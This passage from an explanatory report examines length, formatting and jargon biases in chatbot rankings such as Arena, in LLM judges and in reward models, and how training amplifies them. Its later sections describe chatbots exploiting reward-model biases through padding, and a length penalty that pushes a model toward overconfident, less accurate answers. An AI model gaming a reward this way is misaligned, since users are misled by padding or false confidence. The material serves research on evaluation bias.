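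This is the best evidence that expertise doesn't remove the preference for length. But the participants were volunteers whose ratings had no consequences, and they might have taken more care if a reviewer's reputation had depended on the result. The copied abstracts may also have helped people who didn't know the paper well. Each person rated only one review, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would still have preferred the padded version after seeing both.

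A similar experiment could separate length from substance for lawyers. Researchers would start with an excellent text and a weaker, shorter one on the same task, then prepare three new versions of the weaker text:

| New version of the weaker text | If only length matters | If only substance matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten at the same length | No change | No change |
| Padded with repetition | Excellent text loses support | No change |
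| Expanded to the padded length with useful analysis | Excellent text loses the same support | Excellent text loses support |

Other lawyers would first confirm that the padding added nothing and that the added analysis was useful. Each participant would then compare the excellent text with either the original weaker text or one of its altered versions, chosen at random. The rewritten version would show whether rewriting alone changes people's choices, which the follow-up with 12 lawyers couldn't test. If lawyers chose the excellent text less often when the weaker one was padded, that would be a bias, because a busy lawyer has no good reason to prefer the same analysis in three times as many words. Any further drop with the expanded version would show how much the lawyers valued the added analysis.

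The same design would work for clinicians, with a separate panel scoring accuracy and harmlessness so that any preference the clinicians had for long answers couldn't affect those scores. Researchers could also pay some participants to read both texts in full and let others work at their usual speed. If padding swayed only the second group, the cause would be skimming rather than failing to recognise repetition.

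## Public votes on chatbot answers and the automated judges trained on them

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, type in a question and read answers from two unnamed language models. They then vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site turns these votes into a public ranking by means of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength, β. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

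P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes. The site then rescales the strengths so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead therefore gives odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% chance of winning. Adding two leads multiplies their odds. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A leads C by 200 points and should win about 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

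Giving each model a single score is a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this against 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. Correcting for this hardly changed the ranking.

### Adding length to the formula

A model that wins votes by writing at length can earn the same score as one that wins by being right. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group then running the site, tried to separate the two. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, called style control, adds four terms to the formula, for length and three kinds of formatting:

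P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ is the weight that the votes give to that difference. For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

This makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the result, which usually means that a value of 1 stands for one standard deviation. The computer estimates the strengths and the weights together, and found these weights:

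| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

For two equally strong models with identical formatting, everything in the exponent cancels except the length term. If A's answer is longer by one standard deviation, it wins with probability

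1 / (1 + e^−0.249) ≈ 56%.

That is worth about 43 points on the site's scale. A difference of two standard deviations gives 62%. LMSYS doesn't publish the standard deviation, but if it were 0.3, answers of 650 and 350 tokens would be one standard deviation apart.

The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the formula also includes length. Most of the apparent appeal of lists therefore comes from length, or from whatever else long answers contain.

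### Which models moved

Style control changed the overall ranking as follows. The site gives models the same rank when their scores are too close to distinguish.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
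| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini had ranked level with much larger models but fell below them. Claude 3 Opus gained six places, mostly because of the formatting terms. Length has by far the largest weight, but a model's rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals'. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, though it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard questions.

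In 2025 Arena added emojis and emotional tone to the formula. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. In those cases the tone was part of what the user wanted, but the formula treats it as style. Arena said that Meta had customised the experimental Maverick "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025, a blog on AI).

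The data company Scale AI runs a similar ranking inside its own chat application, where users compare the model they are talking to with a rival. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when 2,000 tokens shorter. If ties make up the rest, the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. These raw figures also reflect which models write the longest answers. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

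The preference has not clearly changed in more recent votes. Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, and *RSI Arena* (2026) applied the same method to two sets of its own votes. The weights for length were 0.169 and 0.394, which mean that, between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 54% of the time in the first set (95% interval 49% to 59%) and 60% in the second (56% to 64%). The 2024 figure of 56% is consistent with both results.

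### Padding and useful content look the same

None of these weights shows that voters like padding. As in the lawyers' original comparisons, where the better text was almost always the longer one, people who cared only about useful content could cast the same votes as people who only counted words. Both groups' votes would then produce the same weight for length.

The strengths β don't solve this, because they capture only how good each model's answers are on average. On a particular question, a model may cover more points than usual and so write a longer answer. If that answer wins, the formula attributes the win to its length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies style control to a French voting site, also warns against treating the adjusted scores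 as measures of skill alone.

Scale AI's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with careful thought, but slow answers may also have been better in ways that the ranking formula left out. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before it answers dropped from second to seventh. If the reasoning had improved its answers, the adjusted ranking understates their quality.

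Researchers can learn more by measuring content as well as length. Hou and colleagues reanalysed votes by scientists, and the advantage of longer answers disappeared once the researchers accounted for content missing from the other answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a similar study of automated judges, which concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

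*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* asked two models for concise or detailed answers and used the resulting rise in scores to calculate length-adjusted scores for ten models. But the paper notes that the instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their length. The adjustment may therefore penalise a model for including useful details.

### Longer and more technical versions of the same answer

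Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to varying one feature at a time in their rewriting experiment. For length and jargon, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o write a pair of answers to each, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then compared these choices with those of four reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score answers and then use to train chatbots.

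| | Preferred the longer version | Preferred the more technical version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7% | 20.9% |
| Reward models | 60.1% | 47.5% |

People clearly preferred the shorter and plainer versions. The percentages match people choosing the longer version in 30 of 89 pairs and the version with more jargon in 19 of 91, after the researchers removed ties and three-way splits.

Raters preferred short answers overall but often disagreed. The study's published agreement rates imply that all three raters chose the same version in only about a sixth of the length pairs, compared with about a third of the jargon pairs. Taking the majority vote also makes a mild preference look stronger. If each rater independently chose the longer version 39% of the time, the majority would choose it about 34% of the time.

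The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs. The models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, so they showed almost no overall preference about it, whereas people disliked it. Their choices also didn't predict which technical answers people would accept, since unrelated choices made at the same rates would differ about 49% of the time.

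The study also covered lists, flattery and vagueness. Across all five features, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the reward models' preference. But people largely shared the reward models' strongest preference, which was for lists. The models chose lists 89.5% of the time.

The rewrites changed the answers' content. In the exercise example, the long answer is more specific than the short one but less certain, because it says only that people "may" benefit. It also adds resistance training. In the jargon example, the plain answer says that exercise helps people maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The technical answer makes the stronger claims that exercise promotes the breakdown of fat in fat cells and brings body mass index to normal.

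The instructions to GPT-4o explain some of this. The length instructions required it to change nothing else. The jargon instructions called for one version suited to technically proficient readers and another that non-experts could easily understand, but didn't require the content to stay the same. Fluent English speakers recruited online judged the pairs. Most of them probably weren't experts, so they had good reason to choose the version written for non-experts. Their choice also fits the easiness effect.

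These results help to explain why public voters favour longer answers. In ordinary answers, extra length usually brings extra content, but the longer rewrites mostly added words, and people rejected them. This is consistent with voters mainly rewarding content.

But padding did raise ratings in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment on conference reviews. Each person there saw only one version, whereas the people here saw both side by side, which makes padding easier to notice. The people here also had to justify their choice in writing, so they may have read more carefully than someone voting on a website.

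### How a small preference can grow

Reward models learn from pairs of answers by the same formula that ranks chatbots, except that each answer gets a score s of its own:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind the four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that could see nothing but jargon would fit these choices by giving technical answers a bonus of

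ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18.

So far nothing has grown, because a bonus of 0.18 predicts that people will choose the technical answer 54.4% of the time.

The preference grows when someone uses the scores to pick a winner. If two answers are otherwise equal, the technical one always scores higher because of its bonus, so a 54.4% preference becomes 100%. If they differ in other ways, the bonus decides only the close cases. If these other differences in score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the technical answer scores higher 57% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it scores higher 81% of the time.

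Training a chatbot can strengthen the preference again. Developers adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores, while holding it close to its original behaviour. In the limit, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out, the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / τ),

where a smaller τ holds the chatbot back less. Take a chatbot that originally uses jargon in half its answers, and suppose the technical answers differ from the plain ones only by the bonus of 0.18:

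| τ | Share of technical answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 85% |
| 0.05 | 97% |

When τ is 1, the chatbot reproduces the preference in the data. When τ is smaller, a slight preference in the data becomes a strong one in the chatbot's answers. Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02 in their experiment, but reward models score on different scales, and real training may not reach this limit.

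Using a reward model to select answers has a similar effect without any training. Suppose a developer generates four otherwise equal answers, each with a 50% chance of containing jargon, and the reward model prefers jargon. It will pick a plain answer only when all four are plain, which happens one time in 16, so about 94% of the chosen answers will contain jargon. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this kind of selection to study how chatbots come to agree with users' mistakes.

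The evidence that this happened for jargon is weak, though the arithmetic shows that it could. The reward models chose the technical rewrite 47.5% of the time, less than the 54.4% in their training data. They may never have learned how much people dislike unnecessary jargon, because the training data contained few examples of it.

Human choices in the training data also poorly explain why reward models prefer longer answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with human choices in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people preferred shorter answers. The reward models must have acquired their preference in some other way. They may have learned to value content that usually comes with length, or inherited the preference from their underlying language models.

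Human preference data do not always strongly favour longer answers. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed a widely used dataset of about 169,000 text pairs, published by the AI company Anthropic. The preferred texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words.

### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model, instead of human voters, to compare two answers directly. Whether these automated judges favour length depends heavily on how researchers test them.

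In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 automated judges, including leading models from early 2026, on a standard set of answers called MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that the bias toward longer answers is now small.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The measure of bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. All five judges also took part in the larger study:

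| Judge | Preference for padding (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Three judges clearly favoured padding, yet their correlations with length were close to zero and no higher than those of the other two. The correlation seems to be a poor test for this bias. The answers in MT-Bench differ in quality as well as length, so a judge could favour padding and still reject many long answers for their mistakes. A near-zero correlation shows that a judge isn't judging by length alone, but padding could still affect its decisions.

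Soumik's test has limits too, because fifty pairs give only rough estimates and the padding may have added something useful to some answers. But Soumik also had the judges compare 25 complete answers with versions that had been cut short. All five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 can reward completeness without rewarding padding. Newer judges haven't been given the padding test, so the small correlations Norman and colleagues found for them aren't much reassurance.

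Formatting influenced the judges more than length did. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings, lists or bold text to plain prose with the same content, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

Some judges reward length even when an answer is irrelevant. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers still scored highly after the researchers matched them with unrelated questions.

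### What correction achieved

The simplest correction adjusts the judge's results without changing the judge. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a method that, like style control, fits a length term to an automated judge's choices and then removes it. This brought the judge's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena. However, the method has the same problem as style control, since the length term can include useful content.

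Another approach changes the judges' instructions. Soumik asked automated judges to score answers on five criteria and reason step by step, then asked again with the answers in the opposite order and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. Agreement with human votes rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that gain may come from declaring more ties on pairs that people had also called ties, and better overall agreement doesn't show that the judges favored padding less.

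Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward models by giving them new examples. They took answers that people had already rejected, had GPT-4o make them longer or more technical, and trained the reward models to rank these versions below the answers people had preferred. The changes, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

| | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
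| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |

After training, the reward models chose the version with more jargon about 22% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did, and agreed with people more than before. They chose the longer version about 45% of the time, down from 60%, but were hardly better at predicting which longer answers people would like. The training examples and the test pairs came from the same rewriting method, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewrites.

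Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. The usual solutions had about 170 to 180 words, and longer versions of the correct ones had 477. An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the correct solution when both were of normal length, but usually picked it when it was long, because the model was rewarding length.

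Several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalized length instead. They were more likely to score a wrong solution above the correct one when the correct one was long. The small language model that lengthened the solutions may also have made them clumsier, which would justify some of the penalty.

Fein and colleagues then removed a signal for length from the reward models' internal activity. They estimated this signal by averaging each model's activity for long correct solutions and for short ones, then taking the difference. Removing it narrowed the gaps. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, the average correlation between score and length fell in size from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy changed little, rising from 62.1% to 62.8% on this task and falling from 70.1% to 69.3% on a broader test.

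Training a chatbot to write less may also unintentionally make it more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model using a reward model's scores minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. Under the heaviest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. None of this happened in training without the penalty.

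They conclude that training began to push the chatbot toward confident answers instead of long ones. Expressions of doubt add length, and reward models tend to score them lower anyway, so the chatbot can easily raise its score by cutting them. A simpler possible explanation for the fall in accuracy is that the chatbot left out reasoning it needed to reach the right answer.

Most evaluations would miss such a change. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases like these and found that none had measured enough to rule it out. Twelve showed that chatbots improved after the correction, but didn't check whether some other bias had grown. Swapping length for confidence could leave readers worse off, because in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, confident wording strongly raised people's trust in an answer, whether or not it was right.
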